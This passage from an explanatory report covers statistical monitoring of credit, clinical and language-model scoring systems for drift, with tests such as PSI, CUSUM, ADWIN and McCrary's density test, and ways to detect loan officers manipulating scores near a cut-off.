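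As an alternative, Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first choose how large a shift in any one category it can tolerate, then test whether the data show a larger one, using the sum of (a − e)² / e. This order is sensible, but they recommend tying the tolerance to sampling error, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, they tolerate a shift of about 0.15 percentage points. Their method then gave its most severe rating to a snapshot in which the largest shift in any category was from 5% to 5.72%, and few managers would rebuild a model over a change that small. A bank that knows what size of shift would cost it money could use that as its tolerance instead.

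A very small band can also dominate the index, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. If a band grew from 0.1% to 2% of the invented lender's applications, it alone would add 0.057 to the index. The paper compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure that cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) but is less sensitive to real shifts.

### Finding which input has moved

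A bank can also calculate the PSI for each input. *CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2017 and 2018 with the loans from 2007–2016 used to train a credit model. The PSI for borrowers' use of their revolving credit rose from 0.097 to 0.331 in a year, while the PSI for annual income stayed below 0.01. The model's overseers would know from this which input to investigate first, but *CredWise* cautions that the figures do not establish why the input changed or whether the model became less accurate.

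An input can shift even when the people it describes have not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's file for a marketing campaign, each person gains an enquiry, and many look riskier than they are. If two inputs shift and their effects on predicted risk cancel out, the average prediction stays the same, and an analyst who watches only that average will miss both shifts.

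The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares cumulative shares and takes the largest gap between them as its statistic. At the invented lender, 50% of applications now fall in the four riskiest bands, compared with 40% before, and this gap of ten percentage points is the largest at any band. With 10,000 cases, random variation would produce a gap above about 1.4 points in less than 5% of samples.

Because the test accounts for the order of the bands, it responds most to a shift in one direction. If every other band gained three points and the rest lost three, the PSI would be 0.093, higher than before, but the largest cumulative gap would be only three points. In very large samples, the test also flags differences too small to matter. It gave the most severe rating to all six snapshots of the South African portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, including one with a PSI of 0.0025.

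Neither measure detects gaming at a cut-off very well. If officers understate the debts of 200 applicants and lift them from band four to band five, the PSI is 0.008 and the cumulative gap is two points. Both are too large to be chance, but banks customarily dismiss values this small. A bunching test checks for this pattern directly by comparing the number of applicants just above the cut-off with the number just below it.

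### Testing many inputs together

Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose the distributions of income and debt both stay the same, but the largest debts now belong to the applicants with the lowest incomes. Separate tests of income and debt would show no change, even though the applicants are much riskier.

One remedy is to mix old and new cases and train a second model to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the two groups are probably similar. Other methods, such as *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), measure the distance between the two groups across all inputs.

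More tests also mean more false alarms. If a team tests 14 independent inputs every day, each at the 5% level, it will get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.36% per test here, but real changes must then be larger for the tests to detect them.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset with 14 inputs. With no drift and 100 cases a day, a PSI threshold of 0.2 raised a false alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of 0.2 days at 200 cases a day, and it was also good at detecting large shifts in people's ages. MMD raised few false alarms but almost never detected the shifts.

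The PSI results fit the theory, but the other results should be read with caution. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30, so 0.2 is suspiciously low, and the alarm rule was probably stricter than the paper describes. Singh also states that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it.

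### Calibration and discrimination

Once loans have had time to default, the lender can check its predictions against the results, starting with *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed default rates. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 5, 4, 3.2, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.3% in bands five to ten. With 1,000 loans a month in each band, that makes 180 predicted defaults a month. The lender should compare each band separately, because too many defaults in one band and too few in another can leave the total at 180.

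*Discrimination* is the model's ability to rank borrowers who default as riskier than those who repay. The standard measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Banks often report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. The lender's AUC, calculated from the bands, is 0.62, so its Gini is 0.24. Both are low partly because the lender refused the riskiest applicants and never sees their outcomes.

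| Situation | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works as built | 180 | 180 | 0.62 |
| Default rate doubles in every band | 180 | 360 | 0.63 |
| Every band defaults at 3% | 180 | 180 | 0.50 |
| All 6,000 loans fall in bands seven and eight | 174 | 174 | 0.53 |

If a recession doubles the default rate in every band, the AUC hardly changes because the riskier bands are still riskier, so a team that monitored only the AUC would miss the extra losses. If every band defaults at 3%, the total is exactly right but the score has become useless. In the last case, the AUC falls only because the borrowers have become more alike. The model's predictions still hold in both bands, so a lower AUC is not enough to show that a model has deteriorated.

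In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its *slope*, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have a real risk of about 11%, and those with a predicted risk of 95% would have a real risk of about 89%.

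| System | AUC before deployment | AUC, first six months | AUC later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first six months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

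In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months, while the change in AUC was small enough to be due to chance. In system D, the AUC fell more than in any other system while the slope fell least, so no single measure would have given the best warning every time. The study comes from one author at one institution and keeps the systems anonymous, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

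Some organisations also need to know how much a model's performance fluctuates. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates a credit model every year by its AUC, calibration error and Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It then averages the size of the yearly changes in AUC and calibration error, whether up or down. A model that improves one year and worsens the next scores badly on this measure, even if its long-run average performance is good.

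### Adding up small deviations

Monthly figures are often too noisy to show whether a model has drifted. With the 200 understated applicants, the fifth band has 66 defaults among 1,200 loans, where the model predicts 60. The monthly count typically varies by seven or eight by chance, so one month with six extra defaults is no evidence of a problem. After a year there would be 792 defaults against a prediction of 720. That excess of 72 is nearly three times the 26 by which the yearly total typically varies by chance.

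The lender can add them up as they arrive instead of waiting for the end of the year. A *sequential detector* updates a running total with each new result and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. One of the oldest is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, chart. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that radiology researchers have used it to track the performance of AI tools.

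Suppose the lender expects 50 defaults a month among 1,000 fifth-band loans and wants to know if the number rises to 60. It subtracts 55, halfway between the two, from each month's defaults and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it resets it to zero, so that a run of good months cannot hide a later problem. If x is this month's number of defaults and S is the sum,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 55)

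The lender investigates when the sum exceeds 20.

| Month | Defaults | Defaults minus 55 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 61 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 57 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 54 | −1 | 10 |
| 7 | 63 | 8 | 18 |
| 8 | 60 | 5 | 23 |

The alarm comes in month eight. No single month had as many as 64 defaults, about two standard deviations above the expected 50, so a rule that tested each month separately would not have raised an alarm.

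A lower limit lets the lender notice a change sooner but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 20, the lender would get a false alarm roughly once in 20 years and would notice a rise to 60 defaults after about five months on average. A limit of 10 would cut the delay to about three months but produce a false alarm roughly every three years. That might be a good trade-off for one model, but a central team with 50 such charts would be investigating more than one false alarm a month.

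CUSUM needs a known starting rate and a size of shift to look for. *ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it discards the older results and continues with the newer ones. In a common version, the difference is too large if it exceeds

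√(2vL / m) + 2L / (3m)

Here v is the variance of the results in the window, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of older and newer results. L is ln(2 ln n / δ), where n is the total number of results and δ sets how readily the method raises an alarm. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

The invented lender might have five years of fifth-band loans that defaulted at 5%. If the rate rose to 6%, ADWIN would need seven or eight months of new loans to detect the change with δ at 5%, and about a year with δ at 0.2%. CUSUM would be faster because the lender would have given it a starting rate and a direction of change to test for. ADWIN would be the better choice if the lender had no reliable starting rate or did not know whether defaults would rise or fall. However, because ADWIN adapts to the recent past, it can miss a slow decline that CUSUM would eventually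 detect by comparing new results with a fixed starting point.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

All of these measures need outcomes, which often come late. Du Pisanie and colleagues define default in a typical way, as three missed payments within 12 months. With that definition, a chart that takes five months to raise an alarm would raise it about 17 months after the first bad loans. In Kopanitsa's study, the usual delay was shortest for a transfer to intensive care, at one to three days, and longest for a confirmed diagnosis, at two to eight weeks.

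An organisation can estimate performance sooner if it assumes that part of the old data still applies. The simplest assumption, called *covariate shift*, is that people with the same recorded data still default at the same rate. The lender then applies its old default rates to the new mix of applicants. With the shares used in the PSI example, it would expect about 161 defaults on 5,000 loans, a rate of 3.2% instead of 3%. The assumption allows for input drift but fails under relationship drift.

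The outcome may also have become more common while each kind of case looks the same as before, which is called *label shift*. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from symptoms. More patients have pneumonia in flu season, but pneumonia still causes the same symptoms. A hospital could estimate the new rate of pneumonia from how common the symptoms have become. The estimate fails if a new strain changes the symptoms.

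The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates of how many borrowers will default. Suppose a lender had 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. Of the defaulters, 80 had low scores, as did 360 of the 900 who repaid, 440 in all. Among 1,000 new borrowers, 480 have low scores. Under covariate shift, people with low scores still default at a rate of 80 in 440 and the others at 20 in 560, so the lender should expect about 106 defaults. Under label shift, 80% of defaulters and 40% of repayers still get low scores, so the lender should expect 200 defaults, the number that would produce 480 low scores.

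The new borrowers' data can't show which answer is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) argues more generally that a method that estimates errors correctly under covariate shift will usually be wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Covariate shift is often the more natural assumption in lending, because a borrower's job and debts help cause a default. Label shift is more plausible in medicine, because the disease causes the symptoms.

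*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome rate and a few inputs to shift at the same time. Unlike some rival methods, it does not require the user to know the new outcome rate or roughly which inputs have shifted. It still assumes that only a few inputs have shifted, and a recession that changed income, savings, debts and job security together could break that assumption.

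These methods are especially vulnerable to gaming. If an officer understated an applicant's debts, an estimate that relied on covariate shift would treat her as the safer borrower she appears to be. The model's estimated performance could therefore improve as officers gamed it more.

Early signs of trouble can supplement the final outcome but not replace it. A lender sees the first missed payment long before the third, though a payment holiday could hide that first sign. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in patients' demographics were, and they appeared before or alongside it. Staff could have seen both as soon as the model made a prediction. The association may not be causal, but counting empty fields takes little effort.

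### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Outcomes are of little use if nobody compares them with the predictions. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

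In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

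At the standard alert settings, the Epic sepsis model flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to figures cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At those rates, among 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, staff would get alerts for about 190 patients. About 23 of them would have sepsis, and staff would get no alert for the other 47 cases.

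Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

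The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert may come too late to give her new information.

Other studies found similar results, though performance varied greatly between hospitals. The meta-analysis covered 922,754 cases and estimated an AUC of 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The failure may therefore be due more to differences between hospitals than to change over time. Without earlier measurements from Michigan, we cannot tell whether the model had drifted there or had never worked well.

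Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and it beat the first version at every site. At thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so the same cut-off would work very differently between hospitals.

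These results leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before they had a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, which an alert could prompt them to do. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

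A model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators count each patient once or count every score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge such models patient by patient. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when they judged each hospital stay once, but only 0.72 to 0.83 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch might prefer the first figure, but a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score should care more about the second.

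By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Even large hospitals with their own models have been late to monitor them. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that a team at Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since starting work in 2019, but only recently paid more attention to monitoring them. They found few published accounts of practical experience to learn from.

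### Language models that change without notice

An organisation that rents a large language model to assess claims or rate applications cannot count on getting the same score for the same answers every time, as it could with a fixed-formula scorecard. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that the supplier may change the model, its safety rules or the equipment it runs on while the customer keeps using the same connection. The paper cites one episode in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests.

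Such changes appear to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model connections from ten suppliers over more than four months. The researchers asked each model for a single token, which is a word or part of a word, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. These probabilities are a sensitive sign of change because they can shift even when the answer stays the same. The researchers compared each result with the recent average and its normal variation, and found 37 suspected changes across 29 connections.

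The researchers could not confirm most of the 37 suspected changes with the suppliers. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which a customer might expect to stay the same. That high share may partly reflect which connections the researchers could monitor. A small shift in probabilities would not necessarily change a customer's decisions.

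As with other drift tests, a more sensitive detector will raise more false alarms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same as before. It also counts the cost of each check, since a customer pays for every request. Possible changes include further training, a switch to less precise numbers to save computing power, and new standing instructions to the model.

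A customer usually cares more about whether its own cases now get different scores than about whether the parameters changed. It can check by rerunning a fixed set of test cases. For example, a welfare agency could submit the same 500 old claims to the model every week. Because the claims never change, new kinds of claimant or caseworkers entering different data cannot explain a change in the scores.

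Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency first needs to know how much the answers normally vary. Suppose about ten of the 500 claims, give or take three, typically cross the cut-off from one week to the next. If 30 cross it one week, the model has probably changed. If 28 of those 30 moved toward an investigation, the change would send more claimants to the agency's investigators.

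The test set should include many claims near the cut-off, where a small change in the score affects the decision, and unusual claims that the model has handled badly before. The agency should keep the original text, instructions and settings, because a change to any of these could alter the scores even if the supplier has not updated the model.

*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that customers set standards for safety and performance and block any update that does not meet those standards until someone has reviewed it. This works if the supplier lets customers stay on the old version. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, customers can only discover the change afterwards and stop using the scores.

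Replay also cannot show whether the model's answers are still right. The agency's model could score all 500 old claims exactly as it did last year and still miss more and more fraud because people have found new ways to commit it. To check for this, the agency has to investigate some new claims and compare the results with the model's scores.

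## Finding manipulation in logs, score distributions and audits

To tell whether someone deliberately shifted a model's scores or default rates, the central team has to check the cases near the cut-off, each officer's work, and each application's change history and supporting documents, because the overall figures can't show whether a shift was deliberate.

### A month of gaming at the invented lender

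In one month, 25 of the invented lender's 100 officers each understate the debts of eight applicants, which moves them from the fourth score band, a failing one, to the fifth, a passing one. The fourth band falls from 1,000 applications to 800, and the fifth rises from 1,000 to 1,200. The PSI is only about 0.008, so a lender that follows the customary thresholds will do nothing. A test that accounts for sample size would detect the shift, because with 10,000 applications n × PSI is 81, far above 16.9, a value that would rarely be exceeded by chance. But the same test would also detect shifts caused by a new branch or an advertising campaign.

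The default rate is even less help. Suppose the 200 borrowers default at 10%, somewhat worse than the 8% that the whole fourth band would produce. The lender then expects 200 defaults among 6,200 loans instead of 180 among 6,000, and its default rate rises from 3.0% to about 3.2%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance variation, is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 6,200) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

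The rise is therefore about one standard error, and luck alone would produce one that large in about one month in seven.

Counting the applications on each side of the cut-off gives much stronger evidence. The two bands next to the cut-off contain 2,000 applications, of which 1,200 now pass. If each application were equally likely to fall on either side, the number passing would typically differ from 1,000 by about 22, so an excess of 200 is far more than chance would produce. The count does not show which officers were responsible.

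### Eighteen cases out of twenty

An officer with a typical mix of applicants has ten in the fourth band and ten in the fifth. After he moves eight of them, 18 of his 20 near-cut-off cases pass. If both sides were equally likely, the chance of 18 or more would be

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The numbers in brackets are the ways of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 passes.

One chance in 5,000 is weaker evidence when the central team is testing 100 officers than when it is testing one. An ordinary 5% test would flag anyone with 15 or more passes out of 20, which would be about two officers a month even if all 100 were honest. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of officers, lowering it to 0.05%. The chance of 17 or more passes is 0.13%, so an officer with 17 is no longer flagged, but one with 18 still is. If all 100 officers were honest, the corrected test would flag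 someone in about one month in 50.

Repeating the test every month means 1,200 tests a year, and correcting for all of them would require 19 passes. The lender could reasonably keep the limit at 18 and accept about one false flag every four years.

A strict limit makes smaller-scale gaming harder to find. An officer who moves three cases a month has 13 passes out of 20, and an honest officer would do at least as well in 13% of months. But over a year he would have 156 passes out of 240, a total that an honest officer would reach only a few times in a million. The team should therefore test accumulated counts as well as monthly ones.

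These corrections account only for chance. If an officer works in a prosperous town where 70% of applications near the cut-off naturally pass, the chance of 18 or more passes is 3.5%, not 0.02%. Another officer may advise weak applicants to pay off a debt before they apply, and so submit few applications that narrowly fail. A third may recheck every failed application and find real mistakes. Any of them could have 18 passes without making any false entries, so the team should treat the flag as a reason to open the files.

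### Testing for a jump at the cut-off

The invented lender's bands each hold 1,000 applications by design, so the team can expect equal numbers on both sides of the cutoff. Real scores are seldom spread so evenly. More applicants may score 60 than 50 for ordinary reasons, but the number should change gradually, without a jump exactly at the cutoff.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned this idea into a formal test. He developed it for researchers who use regression discontinuity, which studies a programme by comparing people just above its cut-off with people just below. The comparison can mislead if people chose which side of the cut-off they were on.

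The inputs are the score of every case and the position of the cut-off. The analyst sorts the scores into many narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off, and counts the cases in each. The analyst then fits one line to the counts just above the cut-off and another to those just below, giving the nearest bins the most weight. The heights at which the two lines reach the cut-off, f₊ and f₋, estimate how densely the cases lie on each side. The output is the difference between their logarithms,

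θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

which is zero if there is no jump. Its standard error is approximately

√[(24 / 5nh) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

Here n is the number of cases and h, the *bandwidth*, is the distance from the cut-off within which cases count.

For the month of gaming, we measure scores in bands and set h to one band. If the applications lie evenly within each band, f₊ is 0.12 and f₋ is 0.08, so θ is about 0.41 with a standard error of 0.10. This jump of about four standard errors is strong evidence. The simple count gave a more extreme result because it was based on the assumption that the two bands should be equal, whereas the density test allows for a slope.

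The density test needs far more cases than one officer handles in a month. For an officer with 18 cases above the cutoff and two below, θ would be 2.2, but its standard error would be about 1.6. The test therefore suits a branch or a whole lender, while the count of passes suits an individual officer.

In McCrary's simulations, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them in roughly 4% to 7% of samples, even with only 1,000 cases. The results depend more on the bandwidth than on the width of the bins. A bandwidth that is too large can make an ordinary curve look like a jump, and one that is too small makes the estimate noisy. McCrary prefers to choose the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide. But an overseer who already suspects a branch could keep trying bandwidths until a jump appeared, so a central team should settle on one before it looks at the data.

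*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) presents a later test that doesn't use bins. The share of cases at or below each score climbs steeply where cases are dense, so its slope gives the density. The analyst fits a curve to this share on each side of the cut-off, then divides the difference between the two slopes at the cut-off by its standard error. The only setting to tune is the bandwidth. The bandwidth that gives the best estimate leaves a small bias, which would cause too many false alarms, so the recommended version chooses the bandwidth for a quadratic curve and then runs the test with a cubic one.

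Cattaneo and colleagues tried the test on Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start grants. The test found no significant jump at the cut-off, with a p-value of 0.61 using the same bandwidth on both sides. This was expected, because federal officials had calculated the poverty index from the 1960 census and counties could hardly have altered it. But an example without manipulation cannot show how well the test detects it. Cattaneo and colleagues also argue that sorting cases into bins makes McCrary's test less powerful, while McCrary cites older research that found little loss in practice.

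Manipulation can make the density estimate less precise. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) points out that manipulation removes cases from one side of the cut-off, leaving fewer from which to estimate the density there.

A test may find no jump only because it had too little data. Fitzgerald (2024) therefore tests whether the data can rule out a jump large enough to matter. He ran 45 tests on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of the tests he could not rule out a jump of 50%, the size of the jump at the invented lender. He infers that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in such research. That goes too far, because failing to rule out a jump is not evidence that one exists.

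His approach is still useful to an overseer. If the hypothetical lender had a month without manipulation and estimated θ at exactly zero, it could rule out a jump of more than about 18%, but a branch with 500 applications and the same estimate could not rule out a doubling.

The density at the cut-off is also hard to estimate when a score has few possible values. The European bank's ratings ran only from 1 to 24, which leaves just a handful of ratings on each side for fitting a line. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016), a conference paper, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such scores. It proposes comparing the number of cases at the threshold with the number expected if frequencies changed smoothly from one value to the next.

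### Gaming without a jump, and jumps without gaming

McCrary gives a hypothetical example in which the density test misses manipulation. Students who fail an exam must attend summer school, which would help half of them and harm the other half, and their teachers know which students it would help. The teachers mark down some students who had just passed and would benefit, and mark up an equal number who had just failed and would not. Many grades are now false, but the number of students on each side of the pass mark has not changed. Loan officers who are paid by volume have little reason to push applicants below the cut-off, so the test works better on them than on officials who want to help some applicants and hurt others.

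A jump also requires people to control the score fairly precisely. If they can influence their scores but chance still plays a part, some will overshoot the cut-off and others will fall short, making the jump less sharp. An officer who sees the new rating after each change can control the score much more precisely.

In McCrary's second example, teachers add points to the grades of randomly chosen students who narrowly failed. The test detects a jump, but a researcher could still measure the effect of summer school correctly because the students were chosen at random. A school inspector would still object, since the grades are false however the teachers chose the students.

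Even a real jump can occur without false records. McCrary describes a training programme open only to people who earn below a certain limit. Some workers reduce their hours to qualify, so earnings bunch below the limit although everyone reports them truthfully. He also tested votes in the US House of Representatives from 1857 to 2004 and found strong evidence of a jump at the point where a bill passes. Members know how their colleagues vote and can trade support, and party leaders have reason to call a vote when they expect a narrow win. These practices can produce a jump without any miscounting, as can the officer's practice of submitting only applications he expects to pass. By contrast, McCrary found no significant jump at the winning margin in popular elections to the House, where millions of voters cannot coordinate so precisely.

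The people being scored may also have caused the jump. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies the country of Georgia, which scores poor households to decide how much cash support they receive. Support falls sharply at a score of 65,000, and the final scores bunch on the side with higher benefits, much as they did in Colombia. But the first scores were smooth, and the records show who requested each reassessment. The share of households that requested one rose from about 10% to 30% at the threshold, while the share that the agency chose to reassess did not jump.

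Households that requested a new interview reported owning less livestock than before. Some may have sold their animals, and others may have hidden them before the inspector came. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that this manipulation raised the state's spending on the households they studied by 25%. An overseer who saw only the final scores could easily have blamed the inspectors.

### What an edit log must keep

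A log has to preserve earlier entries, as shown by the European bank's official systems, which kept only the last trial, and by the overwritten organ-offer responses. For each submission, it should record every value entered, the time, the operator, and the resulting score and decision, and link them to the eventual outcome, such as a default. The records from Georgia are a good reason to also record who asked for a change. Operators should be able to add entries but not alter or delete old ones.

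The log should record the settings used in the calculation as well as the facts about the subject. When Camacho and Conover recalculated Colombia's poverty scores, the part based on household members and income differed from the recorded figure for about 11% of people. Most of the discrepancies concerned income measured in minimum wages, and they appeared in 720 municipalities. The scoring program required the clerk entering the data to type in that year's minimum wage, and a wrong figure would have changed the scores. Without a record of what each clerk typed, it is impossible to tell whether a wrong figure was accidental or deliberate.

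An overseer can look for several patterns in a complete log. Each one also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the log | Why it may indicate gaming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trials mainly on cases that narrowly failed | The operator gains only if the case passes | Operators check failures more carefully |
| Trials a minute apart | There was no time to obtain a new document | The operator noticed a typing error |
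| Recorded debts fall but seldom rise | Lower debts improve the score | Applicants bring proof of repayment |
| A figure falls, rises and falls again | The operator may be looking for a value that passes | The operator is unsure how to count a shared debt |
| Changes stop once the case passes | A pass was the aim | Nobody needs to reopen a finished case |

Patterns are more informative when compared with cases where the operator had little to gain. At the European bank, the ratio of recorded assets to liabilities rose between the first and last trials by 16.9% for applications that had failed at first and by 7.8% for those that had already passed. Some of the increase is evidently routine, and only the difference between the two groups needs a special explanation.

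The complete log also included failures missing from the official records. Berg and colleagues report that 20% of all scoring trials ended below the cut-off, compared with 13% of the final trials. A bank could calculate this gap for each branch without reviewing individual applications.

Practised officers may need fewer trials to manipulate a rating, so trial counts can understate their manipulation. At the European bank, loans made by officers who had run more trials in the previous three months defaulted more often, even after Berg and colleagues controlled for the number of trials on the loan itself. They suggest that experienced officers were more efficient at manipulating the rating. A team that ranked officers only by trials per application might therefore put the most skilled manipulators in the middle of the list.

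### Comparing operators who handle different cases

A central team usually wants to compare operators, but it often has little data on each one. The average officer at the European bank handled about 43 applications and made 21 loans in just over two years. At a default rate of 2.49%, that is about half a default per officer, so the bank could learn almost nothing about an individual officer from defaults. The bank's log held an average of 78.5 trials per officer, which makes it a better basis for comparison.

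HRSA's sample report on an invented organ procurement organisation shows how small numbers can distort a ranking. The organisation placed none of its four pancreases out of sequence, yet its rate of zero ties for ninth highest among 55 organisations. It placed 10 of 98 hearts out of sequence, or 10.2%, about twice the national median of 4.9%. If its true rate were equal to the median, it would still place ten or more hearts out of sequence about 2% of the time, so about one in a group of 55 such organisations would be expected to do so by chance. HRSA leaves an organ out of the monthly graphs when there are fewer than five allocations, which removes the largest swings, but small numbers can still distort the results.

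The comparison should also allow for differences in the cases each officer handles, known as *case mix*. At the European bank, for example, an officer who specialised in large loans to new customers would have run more trials than his colleagues even if he was honest. The team can calculate how many trials a typical officer would have run on the same cases and compare his actual number with that.

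The adjustment must use data that the operator has not yet had a reason to change. If an officer cuts a debt from €23,000 to €10,000, a comparison based on the final figure makes the applicant look like a safer borrower and the officer's other results look more normal. Berg and colleagues used the values from the first trial when they analysed the number of trials. This works if manipulation begins after a rejection, as it seems to have done at the bank they studied, but not if officers falsify the first entry.

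A *multilevel model* can handle case mix and small numbers together. It treats cases as grouped by officer, and officers as grouped by branch, and estimates how much of the variation arises at each level. It then moves each officer's rate toward the average of similar officers, and moves it furthest for officers with few cases. In a simple version, the estimate for an officer with n cases is

w · (the officer's own rate) + (1 − w) · (the average rate), where w = n / (n + k)

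Here k is the variance of individual cases divided by the variance between officers' true rates, so k is larger when those rates differ less.

Suppose that on average 16% of an officer's failed applications later pass, as at the European bank, and that officers' true rates typically differ from this by five percentage points. Then k is about 54. If eight of a new officer's 20 failed applications later passed, or 40%, his estimated true rate is 22.5%. If 80 of a colleague's 200 did, also 40%, her estimated true rate is about 35%, so the lender should look at her files first.

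This caution protects new officers who have had an odd month, but it also delays catching new officers who are cheating. The model also cannot identify why an officer's rate is high. It can adjust for loan size or customer type if someone has recorded them, but not for an officer's habit of asking applicants to bring better paperwork.

### Checking files against documents

Logs and score distributions largely reflect what operators entered. An audit compares those entries with a source outside the operators' control, such as an employer, a credit bureau or a bank statement.

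The auditor must first decide which files to check. If a share q of the files is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false file is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

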